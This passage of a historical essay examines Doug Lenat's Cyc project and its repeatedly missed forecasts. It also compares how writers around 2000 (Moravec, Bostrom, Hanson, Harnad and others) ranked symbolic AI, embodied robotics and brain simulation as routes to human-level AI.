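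His argument gives good reason to think that a learner needs something to build on, but not that people have to supply it in explicit statements, since children acquire common sense without anyone writing it out for them. He had tested learning without much knowledge mainly on two of his own programs. Large language models later learned a great deal of common sense from raw text, which he had thought impossible without a hand-built store of knowledge.

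### The crossover

In 1983, before the project began, Lenat estimated that it would take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, and gave himself a 10 to 20 percent chance of success. In 1985 Lenat and two colleagues proposed a faster schedule in the first published plan. They would encode about 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993. Most articles were a single paragraph, which took about a day to encode, so they expected the work to take 150 person-years, or about twenty people for eight years. They soon decided to encode what encyclopedias leave out instead.

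By 1989 Cyc had about half a million entries. Lenat expected ten times as many by mid-1990 and ten times as many again, or 50 million, by the end of 1994. He thought that at roughly that point it would become cheaper to let the system learn mostly on its own from online texts. He had started in September 1984 and allowed ten years, so he gave "September 1, 1994" as a tongue-in-cheek answer to the question in his title. He fully expected other researchers to accept him again as a learning researcher in the late 1990s.

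He had some evidence for this. The team could increasingly state new facts using concepts it had already defined, so each fact took less work to enter. Cyc also helped its editors by suggesting possible entries, pointing out contradictions and identifying gaps.

In 1995 Cyc had about a million assertions after 100 person-years of work. Lenat had forecast fifty times as many, though the comparison isn't exact because the team had rewritten the knowledge base in a richer language around 1990. Lenat called the number of assertions a red herring. For example, Cyc contained about a thousand occupations, and one rule that they mostly don't overlap replaced about a million statements such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". He was right that a shorter list can contain more knowledge, but he had stated his forecast as a count, and without a count it is hard to tell whether the project was on schedule.

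Lenat kept changing the number of rules he thought Cyc needed. An interviewer in WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994) reminded him that his estimate had risen from one million to two million and then to four. Lenat answered that his team had "drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are", and that they still had 20 to 40 million things to put in over the next decade. At about the same time, he told Time that another million or so rules would be enough for Cyc to start reading the encyclopedia. In his 1995 article, he described the original plan as writing a million axioms by hand, a critical mass that would allow learning to begin in the mid-1990s. He wrote that the project was now approaching that transition and that his hopes for the next ten years were very high.

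These figures range from one million to 50 million, but they do not all contradict each other, because some count general rules and others count every kind of fact. Lenat never published a test that would show when Cyc knew enough to learn by itself.

By June 2001, according to Hiltzik, Cyc had 1.4 million assertions and had taken 500 person-years and $50 million. It now belonged to Cycorp, a company with 65 employees, including about 20 philosophers. Lenat planned to speed up the work by giving away a small part of the knowledge base, OpenCyc, and letting the public add to it, with a technical board checking the additions. The Kurzweil Library's *Firm aims to ‘computerize’ common sense* (2002) reports Lenat's forecast that Cyc would acquire 100 million pieces of knowledge in five years, about as many as a typical person has. He found it difficult to predict what would happen after that.

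Cyc had about 1.5 million assertions at the time, according to Stanford Magazine, so it would have had to grow almost seventyfold by 2007. After more than 25 years of work, it contained 5 million. Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc in 2017.

The latest totals come from Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc*, a long history based on archived documents. Tsai (2025) quoted the essay in *Obituary for Cyc* that April. The table shows Lenat's expectations alongside the size of the knowledge base and the work already done.

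| Year | Size | Labor so far | What Lenat expected or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 500,000 entries | No figure given | 50 million entries and the crossover by the end of 1994 |
| 1995 | 1 million assertions | 100 person-years | The move to learning was close |
| 2001–2002 | 1.4 to 1.5 million | 500 person-years | 100 million pieces of knowledge by 2007 |
| 2016 | 15 million | No figure given | Mostly specialist knowledge left to add |
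| About 2022 | 30 million | 2,000 person-years | Cyc should work together with language models |

If the crossover had happened, the number of assertions would have grown much faster than the labor. By 1995 the team had averaged 10,000 assertions per person-year. The rate fell to about 1,000 between 1995 and 2001, then rose to about 19,000 after 2001. The average over the whole project was 15,000. These figures are rough, because employees also wrote software and worked for customers, but they show no sign that the system had begun to teach itself.

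Part of the later growth may also have come from material that was easier to enter. The team once estimated that a single common-sense rule took 80 minutes, including testing. A lightly trained specialist could enter up to 100 facts an hour into a terrorism database that Cycorp built between 2004 and 2008. That is more than a hundred times as fast, but a date or a group's membership adds much less to common sense than a rule about how people behave.

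Cyc passed two million assertions, the level implied by "another million or so", sometime in the 2000s, but it still could not read well enough. In a 2006 test, human reviewers judged that it translated English sentences into CycL correctly only about half the time. A person therefore had to check every sentence, which took much of the labor that reading should have saved. Lenat and Marcus (2023) acknowledged in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that Cycorp's staff were still checking each new assertion by hand before adding it.

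### What Cyc could do

Cyc was good at finding information that makes no sense. In 1995 Lenat described a working prototype that could check personnel records and find employees who had joined the company before they were born or listed themselves as their own emergency contact. It could also compare several databases and find a person who seemed to be paying for dinner in different cities on the same night. An ordinary program can make such checks only if a programmer thinks of each one in advance, whereas Cyc could derive many of them from general assertions about people and time.

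Cyc could also find things the user had not explicitly mentioned. Asked for a picture of people relaxing, it returned a photograph of men holding surfboards. In a demonstration for the Defense Department, an engineer said they would be discussing anthrax, and Cyc prompted the engineer to specify whether this meant the heavy metal band, the bacterium or the disease. When it was asked about the bacterium's effect on people, its reply included the assumption that the question was not about *People* magazine.

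The most impressive result Hiltzik reports is from July 1998, when the Pentagon gave Cyc and a dozen other AI systems the same test. Each team received 300 pages of difficult material to encode, then a series of complicated strategic questions. Cycorp said that Cyc scored higher than all the others put together, and the Pentagon made it the core of a new research program. If Cycorp's claim is accurate, Cyc was well ahead of other systems of its kind. But engineers had encoded the material, so the test measured how well Cyc could reason with knowledge people had given it, not whether it could learn.

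Wood reports in *The Cost of Common Sense* that Cycorp had 54 employees in its tenth year and sold services to finance its long-term goal. Lenat told Wood that perhaps half of the company's funding pushed it in the direction it needed to go. This may help explain why progress was slow, though Cyc was useful enough to support a company for decades.

In 2016 Lenat began a push to sell the technology through Cycorp and through Lucid, a company founded the year before. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he gave Cyc's "doneness" as one reason, meaning that most of what remained to add belonged to particular fields such as finance or oncology. Lucid was working with banks to detect insider dealing, where even an ordinary fact can be a useful clue, such as that two people who used to sit together probably know each other. Anderson's *Treating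 Computers Like Toddlers* lists Goldman Sachs and the National Security Agency among Cyc's reported users.

The best-documented customer is the Cleveland Clinic, which used Cyc to find patients for medical studies. A doctor could type a request for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation, and the system would find them and explain the selection. The doctor used restricted English and chose among Cyc's suggested interpretations. Lenat said in 2019 that the team had added about 120,000 assertions for the clinic, but that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already there. This reuse is the strongest evidence that a general store of knowledge was worth having. However, nobody has published a comparison with a system built only for the clinic, which might have answered the questions just as well at lower cost.

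### The case against Cyc

Some critics thought Lenat had misunderstood intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, told Hiltzik that intelligence is about making decisions with imperfect knowledge and among options that are only partly good, not about having vast amounts of facts. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because Lenat tried to make Cyc reason with imperfect knowledge by using defaults and competing arguments. To support it, Hofstadter would need an example of a decision that Cyc could not reach however many facts it had.

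Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, spent two and a half hours trying out Cyc with one of its engineers, probably in 1994. He was impressed by how well it found inconsistencies between databases. But when he asked "Can people run?" and "How big is the Earth?", the program seemed to get stuck searching for the relevant facts. Pratt concluded that "Cyc didn't know what it knew." Cycorp's programmers later told him they had fixed the problem. The session still showed that such a program must be able to find the facts entered into it when somebody asks a question.

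Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut* quotes an article in which David Auerbach described a growing programming burden as Cycorp specified both rules and their exceptions. Cats have four legs, for example, but some have lost one. Lenat's defaults make this easier than Auerbach suggests, because Cyc can assume that a cat has four legs until somebody enters a fact about that particular cat. But people still have to foresee the exceptions that matter. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after melting, just as it would still be bronze, because nobody had entered that a statue has to keep its shape.

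Cyc's secrecy made all of this hard to judge. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who are sympathetic to symbolic methods, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Organizations had tested it but kept the results private. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher, called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which shares many of Lenat's aims, describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm and suggests the system's closed nature may be the reason.

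Liu makes the most detailed case that Cyc failed, and puts its total cost at $200 million. Liu collected old technical reports, recorded talks and deleted web pages, and quotes Lenat's forecasts at length, so readers can see how they changed. This evidence supports the conclusion that Cyc never reached the crossover, and Lenat's own descriptions of how his staff worked confirm it.

Liu's other conclusions need more caution. The essay becomes openly polemical toward the end, and some of its criticism comes from anonymous former employees on an internet forum, whose accounts Liu admits are unverified. One of them wrote that programmers stayed up late hand-coding answers that Lenat believed Cyc had worked out from general principles. This is plausible in a company with customer deadlines, but nobody has shown how common it was. Liu also finds no sign that common sense gave Cycorp a commercial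 advantage, but the company kept its methods and most of its contracts secret, so we wouldn't expect to see much evidence of one even if it existed.

Some of Liu's numbers also conflict with earlier reports. Liu estimates that an assertion cost about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. But Hiltzik's 2001 figures, $50 million and 1.4 million assertions, work out to about $36 per assertion. Any estimate of how much cheaper it became to enter assertions therefore depends heavily on which press reports it uses.

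### Lenat's last defense

Lenat wrote in 1995 that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd had begun the work with little chance of success but saw no alternative. Hiltzik reports that Lenat later compared it to spending twenty years clearing a mattress from a road so that other drivers could get past. If no other method could give machines common sense, the work was worth attempting even with a small chance of success, and a few missed dates were no reason to stop.

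Lenat wrote his last paper with Gary Marcus, shortly before Lenat died in 2023. By then, language models had weakened the claim that there was no alternative. Lenat and Marcus argued that these models produce answers that are plausible but not necessarily correct. Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and where each piece of knowledge came from, so people can check even a long argument. They concluded that a trustworthy general AI would have to combine the two methods.

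This is a reasonable defense of explicit reasoning, particularly for decisions in medicine or finance that somebody may have to audit later. A visible chain of steps is only as reliable as the assertions in it, but a person can find and correct a mistaken assertion. The defense supports the original forecast much less, because Lenat presented Cyc in 1989 as the way to make machines learn and in 2023 mainly as a way to make them reliable.

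### McCarthy's "maybe 5 years, maybe 500 years"

McCarthy agreed with Lenat that human-level AI needs common sense, and he too wanted to express it in logic, which he called "the most awkward" approach "except for all the others that have been tried". But in slides dated March 23, 2004, McCarthy (2004) doubted that more Cyc axioms of the same kind, computers a thousand times faster or bigger neural networks would be enough. He thought researchers most likely needed fundamental new ideas. His forecast for when human-level AI would arrive was "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years."

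One of McCarthy's examples shows what he thought was missing. A student has to find the height of a building with a barometer. The textbook answer is to measure the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But the student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. An unlimited number of everyday facts might help. A programmer can add an axiom for each solution, but McCarthy wanted a program that could bring in facts nobody had marked as relevant.

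McCarthy also wanted programs that could accept a new fact without being redesigned. In a well-known puzzle, missionaries and cannibals have to cross a river in a small boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. People adjust at once when told that one missionary can walk on water, but a program that has turned the puzzle into a table of who is on which bank may need rewriting. Cyc's defaults and contexts were meant to provide this flexibility, and McCarthy had worked on similar methods himself, but he regarded the general problem as unsolved.

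Twenty years after Lenat's Cyc project began, McCarthy still listed as an open question what a system must have built in before it can learn from books and by questioning people. Lenat had been answering that question with a number of rules since the 1980s.

McCarthy's range of five to 500 years was so wide that it was almost certain to be right, so he deserves little credit for accuracy. His comments on Cyc are easier to check and have held up, since the crossover did not come even though the knowledge base grew about twentyfold after 2004. He looks less right about bigger neural networks, because size contributed a great deal to the success of language models, though new designs and training methods did too. He did allow for something like these models, writing that a learning system might reach human level without researchers coming to understand how to represent the knowledge a machine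 needs to achieve its goals. If logic succeeded, he wrote, they would have that understanding.

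## How did people around 2000 compare the three routes?

McCarthy would not give a date for human-level AI, but several writers of the same period predicted which route would reach it first. They often described the routes as being in a race, although they disagreed about what would count as human-level AI, and some of them were working on one of the routes themselves.

### Lenat against Brooks

Time's profile of Lenat and Brooks probably appeared in the issue of March 25, 1996. That week's cover story was about the philosophical questions raised by machines like Deep Blue, according to Time's *Contributors* (1996). The profile treated chess as a problem from ten years earlier, when researchers had competed to give programs deep expertise in one narrow field, such as chess or medical diagnosis. By 1996, it said, the ambitious projects aimed at breadth, and nobody was pursuing it as boldly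 as Lenat and Brooks. The profile considered even a comparison with the rival polar explorers Amundsen and Scott inadequate, because the two men had a deep philosophical disagreement as well as a personal rivalry. Brooks had considered naming his robot Psych! to annoy Lenat.

Lenat thought Brooks's attempt to retrace the steps of evolution was a dead end. He said the simple tricks that worked for insect-like robots would never "scale up" to human reasoning, and that in any case "the world has enough insects". Brooks objected that Lenat's Cyc had no senses.

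In *Four Paths to AI*, Connell and Livingston (2007) distinguish objections to a particular technology from objections to the whole method behind it. In their example, a pacifist tells a hawk that a gun won't solve his problem, when the pacifist's real objection is to fighting. Lenat and Brooks were each objecting to the other's method, so making Cog more agile or adding another million rules would not have settled their disagreement.

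In *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, Kirsh (1991) traced the field's disagreements to five assumptions. The first two are that any intelligence above insect level needs explicit knowledge and some kind of reasoning, and that researchers can study thinking separately from perception and movement. The other three are that something like English or logic can describe the steps of thought, that researchers can leave learning until later, and that a single architecture underlies nearly all thinking. Researchers in the logical tradition accepted almost all of these. Builders of neural networks rejected at least two and gave learning a central place, while Brooks rejected all five.

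Lenat's plan depended heavily on the second assumption. He and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum wanted to identify the concepts behind common sense first, and only later ask how a concept connects to the things it stands for. Kirsh explains that this order looked reasonable because creatures with different senses and limbs would each need a different answer to the later question. In a reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum, Brian Smith worried that answering that question might be most of the problem, in which case Cyc's ten-year head start on Cog covered only the smaller part.

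Time nonetheless put Lenat ahead "at least for now", because he was closer to having something to sell. The World Wide Web was growing too fast for search engines that only matched keywords, whereas Cyc could match a request for happy people to a caption about a father seeing his daughter's first steps. But the magazine thought Pattie Maes, a former student of Brooks's, might beat Lenat to market. Her company's music service, Firefly, asked people to rate recordings, found other users with similar tastes, and recommended what those users liked. It needed neither hand-written common sense nor a body, because it drew on thousands of people's ratings. Closeness to market was a fair measure of a program's usefulness in 1996, but it was weak evidence about which program would reach human-level intelligence.

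### Moravec's three-way ranking

Moravec was unusual in ranking all three routes together. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) judged that imitating nervous systems directly was very slow, partly because examining a working brain in detail is tedious, though he allowed that new instruments might change this. Reasoning programs had succeeded with some aspects of rational thought, but he estimated that these made up "about one millionth of the problem". He expected robotics to make the fastest progress on the hardest problems. *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995) repeats this ranking almost word for word.

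He did not explain where the millionth came from. It matches the ratio of a 1993 personal computer's speed, about 10 MIPS, to the ten million MIPS he then thought a brain needed. If that was his reasoning, the figure compares computing power and does not measure how much of the difficulty remained, since a small program can be very hard to write.

In his 2000 essay, Moravec argued more carefully, comparing the routes by their grain, meaning the size of the brain parts that a program imitates one by one. At the finest grain, engineers simulate every neuron. This takes the most computing, but they only have to copy the network. At a coarser grain, a program does the job of a few hundred neurons at once, as an edge detector does. It runs much faster, but somebody has to discover it. At the coarsest grain, a program would reproduce human thought without imitating any brain parts. It might even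 run on the computers of 2000, but finding it might require "lifetimes of work by world-class geniuses", and perhaps more ability than people have.

Brain simulation therefore needs the most computing and the least insight, symbolic AI needs the least computing and the most insight, and robot perception falls in between. This comparison predicts how faster computers would affect each route. Every doubling of computing power makes a detailed simulation more practical, but it gives symbolic AI researchers no new ideas about how to represent knowledge. Moravec also imagined a compiler (a program that translates other programs) that could turn a neuron-by-neuron simulation into efficient code, though he admitted that such a compiler would by itself be solving the problem of AI.

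Moravec ranked brain simulation behind robotics, although on this argument alone cheap computing should have favored it in the long run. His reason was a rule he took from Valentino Braitenberg, who studied small nervous systems and designed artificial ones. The rule, "downhill synthesis and uphill analysis", means that it is usually easier to build a circuit that behaves in a certain way than to work out how an existing circuit does so. Moravec thought researchers might be able to simulate whole animal nervous systems within a few decades, including their hormones and changing connections, but would understand the simulations too poorly to modify them. He also expected such detailed simulations to be expensive to run and to raise ethical objections as they approached human scale. He concluded that neuroscience would gain a great deal from this work, though not quickly enough "to win the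 race".

The work on artificial brains supports Braitenberg's rule. De Garis's group evolved a circuit that could detect a moving line, but they had no idea how it worked, and neuroscientists with a complete wiring map of the roundworm still cannot explain all of its behavior. The rule is a serious problem for anyone who wants to extract the brain's principles and program them, as Bostrom wanted to, because that requires analysis. It is less of a problem for someone making an exact copy of a brain, who needs to explain much less. The rule also gives no reason to prefer robots to Cyc, since engineers build both from scratch.

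Moravec argued against reasoning programs. People cannot observe most of what goes on in their own minds, he said, so they cannot write it down as rules, and the hidden processes work on far more data than the ones they can observe. He therefore expected such programs to lack even verbal common sense for decades, and thought a finished Cyc would still have no visual or tactile understanding. He compared thinking to ripples on a deep pool and existing programs to puddles. He thought engineers could deepen robot perception by adding computing power, but doubted that anyone could start with reasoning and then build the processes beneath it.

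He based his case for robots on the precedent of evolution, and added that engineers could use trial and error whenever insight failed. He acknowledged that the robot route was "currently an underdog" and that the robot industry was tiny.

Moravec's comparison is weakest where he ranks the other two routes lower because so little was known about them. No human-level mind had ever come from starting with reasoning and working downward, or from simulating neurons, and he wrote that "we really don't know how hard doing either may be". That is a good reason to be unsure about both routes, but one of them may still be easier than building a robot.

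### Bostrom and Hanson

Bostrom gave Cyc only a few sentences. He wrote that people had "spoon-fed" it for over a decade and that it might be good for some practical tasks, but that it "hardly seems like an approach that will convince AI-skeptics" that superintelligence could arrive in the foreseeable future. He turned instead to methods that need less human input.

This objection is to using Cyc as an argument, and a program can work even if it persuaded no one beforehand. Bostrom was making the case that superhuman AI might arrive by about 2033, so he chose the route that best supported it. In his 2008 postscript he pointed out that he had used the word "case" deliberately, and that someone could also make a case against. His preference for brain-like learning is therefore weaker evidence about which route would succeed first than it initially appears.

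In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) divided the problem of building human-level AI into hardware, software, and devices for sensing and acting. He argued that the human brain proves the software problem has a solution, so one approach is to copy it. Neuroscientists already had reasonably good models of the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, and engineers had built a silicon retina and a silicon cochlea that worked like the natural ones. Researchers could build on such work to make a system that learned like a toddler, and then educate it. Alternatively, tiny machines might one day take apart a frozen brain and record every neuron and synapse. Bostrom described classical AI as an unsuccessful attempt to write out a mature mind in code.

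Bostrom did not include robotics as a route in his comparison. Cameras and robot arms already existed, so he called this part of the problem "trivial". Moravec thought that seeing and moving made up most of the problem. They disagreed less than it seems, because Bostrom counted interpreting a camera's images as software. He was still wrong about the arms, as the trouble with robot hands showed. That mistake would matter a good deal for a machine doing housework, but much less for one doing only mental work.

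Robin Hanson made the best argument for copying a brain exactly in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He started from the possibility that designing an intelligent system is one of the hardest tasks people will ever attempt. In that case, computers would probably match the brain's speed long before anyone could program them to think. Meanwhile, neuroscientists might learn to model small parts of the brain, such as single cells or synapses, well enough to predict how each part responds to its neighbors. They could then upload a whole brain. If the modeled parts behaved correctly, the model would act like the original person, even if nobody understood how the brain as a whole produced thought.

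Hanson compared uploading to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows the language a program uses can port it without understanding what it does, but has to understand it to rewrite it from scratch. This is a good answer to Braitenberg's rule, since someone who only ports a brain has much less to analyze. But researchers still have to learn the brain's "language", meaning how each neuron behaves, and they had not done so by 2025. Hanson's argument shows that an upload needs less theory than a newly designed mind, but not that neuroscientists will find the theory they lack sooner than AI researchers find theirs.

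He also saw that an almost correct upload might be worthless. A model that got an important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, would probably go mad. A good one could earn a living by writing novels or doing mathematics, even with very crude eyes and fingers. Investors would therefore have an excellent reason to fund the last step but little reason to fund the earlier ones.

Some writers rejected the idea that one method had to win. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, argued in *Logical vs. Analogical* that there is "no one best way to represent knowledge". A rule that looks general in a small artificial world needs more and more exceptions as researchers expand that world. The Australian writer Damien Broderick listed separate paths in 2000 and expected progress on each to speed up the others. If he was right, reaching the goal first would be weak evidence of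 a route's merits, because its supporters would have relied on work from the others.

### The criteria they used

Most of these arguments rest on four criteria, though few of the writers listed them. The table shows how each route looked around 2000.

| Criterion | Brain simulation | Embodied robotics | Symbolic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Working brains exist, but nobody had copied one | Evolution led from simple animals to people | No known mind began with reasoning |
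| Missing theory | How neurons behave, or which learning rules the brain uses | How to get from reflexes to reasoning, perhaps by trial and error | How to represent knowledge and find the relevant facts |
| Main cost | Scanning and computing | Building and testing robots | Entering knowledge by hand |
| Products along the way | Mostly tools for biology and medicine | Cleaning machines and warehouse vehicles | Search tools and database checks |

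The precedents support different conclusions. Bostrom used the brain to show that human-level intelligence is possible. Moravec used evolution to show that it can be reached through a series of useful intermediate steps, which is more relevant to how to build it. But evolution took half a billion years and enormous numbers of animals, so it does not show that a company would have the time and resources to follow the same path. Supporters of brain-like learning had a faster precedent, since a child reaches adult intelligence in about twenty years, but engineers would first have to reproduce what a newborn starts with.

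The lack of a precedent was not a strong argument against symbolic AI. Birds showed that flight was possible, but as Connell and Livingston point out, airplanes did not need feathers or flapping wings. They use the example to warn against copying a brain without a theory of how it works, because engineers then cannot tell which details matter. The example also applies to robotics, since building intelligence might not require following evolution's order of development.

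Discussing missing theory in the same paper, Connell and Livingston put the strategies behind Cyc and Cog, which Time had presented as opposites, in one category they call "emergence". Supporters of this strategy think they already have the essentials and need only more of something, which was everyday facts for Cyc and more abilities combined in one body for Cog. The strategy sometimes works, as it did for Deep Blue, which owed most of its strength to searching further ahead. But Connell and Livingston ask whether anyone can tell from early progress that performance will level off too low, and neither Lenat nor Brooks had a good way to tell.

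The routes differed less in cost than critics of Cyc implied. According to Stanford Magazine, Cyc, whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, had used $60 million and 600 person-years of work by the early 2000s. Bostrom mentions a single supercomputer that cost $94 million and reached only 3 percent of his low estimate of the brain's processing power. The American government had ordered it in the late 1990s for work on nuclear weapons. A rich country could easily have afforded several projects like Cyc. The serious doubt about Cyc was whether it would ever stop needing people to enter knowledge by hand.

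Writers disagreed about which route was most likely to yield useful products before reaching human-level intelligence. Time put Lenat ahead because Cyc was closer to practical use in 1996. Moravec favored robots because he expected several decades of sales, with customers paying for each new generation. Bostrom thought that every step toward superintelligence would bring enormous economic payoffs, so on his view this criterion hardly distinguishes the routes.

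### Who favored their own route

Lenat, Brooks and Moravec each preferred the route they were working on. Researchers naturally work on what they think will succeed, so this preference does not imply dishonesty, but it means their rankings provide little evidence beyond the reasons they gave. Moravec also had a commercial interest, since he hoped to sell his navigation programs.

These researchers were generally better at finding faults in other routes than at showing that their own would work. It was reasonable for Brooks to criticize a program that knew cups only through words, and for Lenat to criticize robots whose reflexes never developed into reasoning. Both criticisms could be correct, in which case neither route would be ahead of the other.

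Bostrom was not promoting a machine, though he was arguing for a position. Hanson is the most interesting exception, because he had spent nine years in AI research and still thought uploads might come before programmed intelligence. He based his view that AI is hard on that experience, and noted that many AI researchers disagreed. His view deserves some weight on how hard it was to write intelligent programs with the methods of the time, but less on how soon anyone could scan a brain, which was not his field.

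### Why the dates cannot be ranked

Lenat's forecast date for the crossover was the earliest, at 1994. Bostrom's dates came next, with 2004 at the earliest for the hardware and 2012 for the brain's basic principles. Moravec's date for a humanlike robot, 2040, was the latest, even though he expected robotics to contribute the most.

The order is odd because the dates refer to different stages of the work. At the crossover, Cyc would only have begun to learn mostly by reading. In 2004, a supercomputer would have been as fast as a brain but had no suitable program to run. Bostrom guessed that by 2012 researchers would know enough to start building a machine that learns as a child does, which people would then have to teach. Only the 2040 date was for a finished machine.

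Moravec's ranking avoids this problem because he gave no dates for the other routes when he compared them, but the lack of dates also makes the ranking hard to test. He did not say how far behind he thought brain simulation was, or how confident he was in the order. If a simulated brain had arrived a year before his robot, he would have been wrong about which came first but nearly right about how difficult both were.

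None of these writers gave a date for each route to pass the same test, such as doing the jobs that people do for pay, which a fair comparison would need. The most comparable forecasts are Moravec's date of 2040 for a humanlike robot and Bostrom's suggestion in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that everything needed for intelligent machines might exist within fifty years, or by 2050. Bostrom presented this as a possibility to take seriously and added that some method nobody had yet thought of might be faster. The two dates are too close together, and Bostrom's is too imprecise, to rank one route ahead of the other.

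## Would the route easiest to combine with others arrive first?

Damien Broderick expected progress on each route to speed up the others. If he was right, researchers who can easily use what their rivals have built might finish first, even with a method that is slower on its own.

### The argument

No writer around 2000 seems to have set this argument out in full, but we can assemble it from texts on related questions:

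1. Human-level AI needs several abilities, and each route produces some of them quickly and others slowly.
2. Researchers on one route can use working parts that researchers on another have built.
3. Joining the parts takes time, and more time on some routes than on others.
4. Therefore the route with the lowest joining cost may reach human level first, even if another route would be faster alone.

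The argument depends on integrability, meaning how cheaply a route can take in working parts made by other routes.

Few people would have disputed the first premise. In *Alternative Paths to Intelligent Systems*, Pohl compares logical reasoning, neural networks and layered systems of the kind Brooks built, and finds strengths and weaknesses in each. Logical reasoning is precise but works within a model of the world that people have largely defined in advance. A neural network can recognize something that resembles its training examples without matching any of them exactly, but it does not understand what it has recognized.

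Moravec relied on the second premise in *Mind Children*. He wrote in 1988 that bottom-up work would one day meet the traditional top-down work more than halfway, bringing the practical competence and common sense that reasoning programs lacked. Fully intelligent machines would result when somebody drove the "golden spike" that united the two efforts. The original golden spike completed the American transcontinental railroad in 1869, joining tracks built from the east and the west. Both tracks were the same width, so trains could run straight through, but nobody had built robot perception and logical reasoning to a common standard.

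By 2000 Moravec had a more definite plan, in which his fourth generation of robots would adopt their reasoning systems from traditional AI. He doubted that reasoning programs could instead acquire the underlying perception. This is the closest argument from the period to the integrability argument, because it implies that robotics could incorporate symbolic AI but not the reverse. But Moravec backed robotics because evolution had taken that path, and he did not estimate how long it would take to combine the two.

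Bostrom considered a similar question about finished machines. If one AI had become outstanding in some field, he wrote, engineers could copy its program or its connection strengths into later AIs, which would perform just as well without repeating the training. He was less sure that anyone could combine the best parts of several AIs in one, which would depend on how far the AIs consisted of standardized modules. Copying a whole program is easy because nothing in it has to fit anything new. The integrability argument holds only if researchers can do the harder task of combining parts, and can do it before any human-level machine exists.

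A few years after the Deep Blue match, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined Kasparov and Deep Blue merged into a single player with the champion's judgment and the ability to examine millions of positions a second. This player would be stronger than either, but somebody would first have to connect the two. Deep Blue judged positions with a scoring formula, and nobody knew how to write Kasparov's intuition as one.

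### A worked example

Suppose that human-level AI needs only perception, knowledge and reasoning, and that researchers work on all three at the same time. The joining time is how long it takes to make the parts work as one machine after the last part is ready. All the figures in the table are invented and are in years.

| Route | Perception | Knowledge | Reasoning | Finished alone | Joining cost | Finished with others' parts |
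|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 25 | 30 | 35 | 35 | 20 | 40 |
| Embodied robotics | 15 | 35 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Symbolic AI | 40 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 18 | 38 |

A team working alone finishes when its slowest part is ready, which is year 35 for brain simulation and year 40 for robotics and symbolic AI. Robotics is the first to achieve perception, in year 15, and symbolic AI is the first to achieve reasoning, in year 10, and knowledge, in year 20. If the teams share their work, they therefore have all three parts by year 20.

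The roboticists need another 10 years to join the parts and finish in year 30. The symbolic AI researchers finish in year 38, slightly sooner than they would alone. The brain simulators would need until year 40 if they used their rivals' work, so they continue alone and finish in year 35. Robotics comes first, although it would have tied for last on its own and gets two of its three parts from symbolic AI. Finishing first would therefore be a poor measure of which group had done most of the work.

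Every team that uses shared parts has to wait for the same ones, so among those teams, the one that needs the least time to combine them always finishes first. It can still lose to a team working alone. Here the parts are ready 15 years before brain simulation would finish by itself, so simulation alone finishes first if every team needs more than 15 years to combine the parts.

One missing part can also reverse the result. If symbolic AI never delivered the knowledge, much as Cyc never reached its crossover, the next source would be brain simulation in year 30. The roboticists would then finish in year 40, no sooner than if they had worked alone, and simulation would again come first.

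A forecaster in 2000 had some evidence about how quickly each route was producing each ability, but much less about how hard the routes would be to combine, and some of that was discouraging. The robot arms that struggled with a few blocks in the 1970s show that good reasoning was little help to a robot that could hardly see, although they don't show how much of the trouble came from weak vision programs and how much from joining the parts.

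### Harnad's objection

The example assumes that enough work will join any two parts. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave a reason to doubt that this holds for symbols. He described someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every definition leads to more symbols they don't understand. Somebody who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings, because they know what people are likely to write about. A program with nothing but symbols has no such knowledge. Harnad added in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature would not help.

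In his view, the symbols in a program have meaning only for the people who read them. He proposed to ground them, meaning to connect them to the things they stand for, in stages:

- The system first stores copies of the patterns that objects produce on its senses. These are enough to judge how alike two horses look.
- It then learns which features distinguish horses from everything it might confuse with them, and attaches the name "horse" to those features. Harnad thought neural networks were a natural choice for this step, because they can learn from examples paired with the correct names.
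- Finally, it combines names into descriptions. If the system can already recognize horses and stripes, it can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes and identify one the first time it sees it.

Harnad therefore favored combining neural networks with symbols. He thought each made up for a weakness in the other. Networks can learn to recognize things, but their internal patterns don't combine by rule as the words of a sentence do. Symbols combine that way but lack any connection to what they refer to.

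Harnad objected to building the parts separately and joining them later. Some supporters of symbolic AI thought a finished reasoning program needed only to be connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad replied that finding the right way was practically the whole problem of explaining thought. He called the hope that top-down and bottom-up work would meet in the middle "hopelessly modular", and this criticism applies directly to Moravec's golden spike. In the worked example, roboticists who could not use ready-made symbols would have to develop their own knowledge and reasoning, and would finish in year 40, after brain simulation.

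As evidence, Harnad pointed to the strange mistakes of symbolic programs. A program might answer questions about a scene sensibly, then get wrong whether a telephone stays where it is after somebody hangs up and leaves the room. He thought adding more facts would only define symbols in terms of more symbols. Such mistakes were common, and Cyc similarly treated a melted statue as still a statue, but they don't establish that missing senses were the cause. McCarthy blamed the difficulty of bringing in relevant facts that nobody had marked as relevant, which would also explain the telephone mistake.

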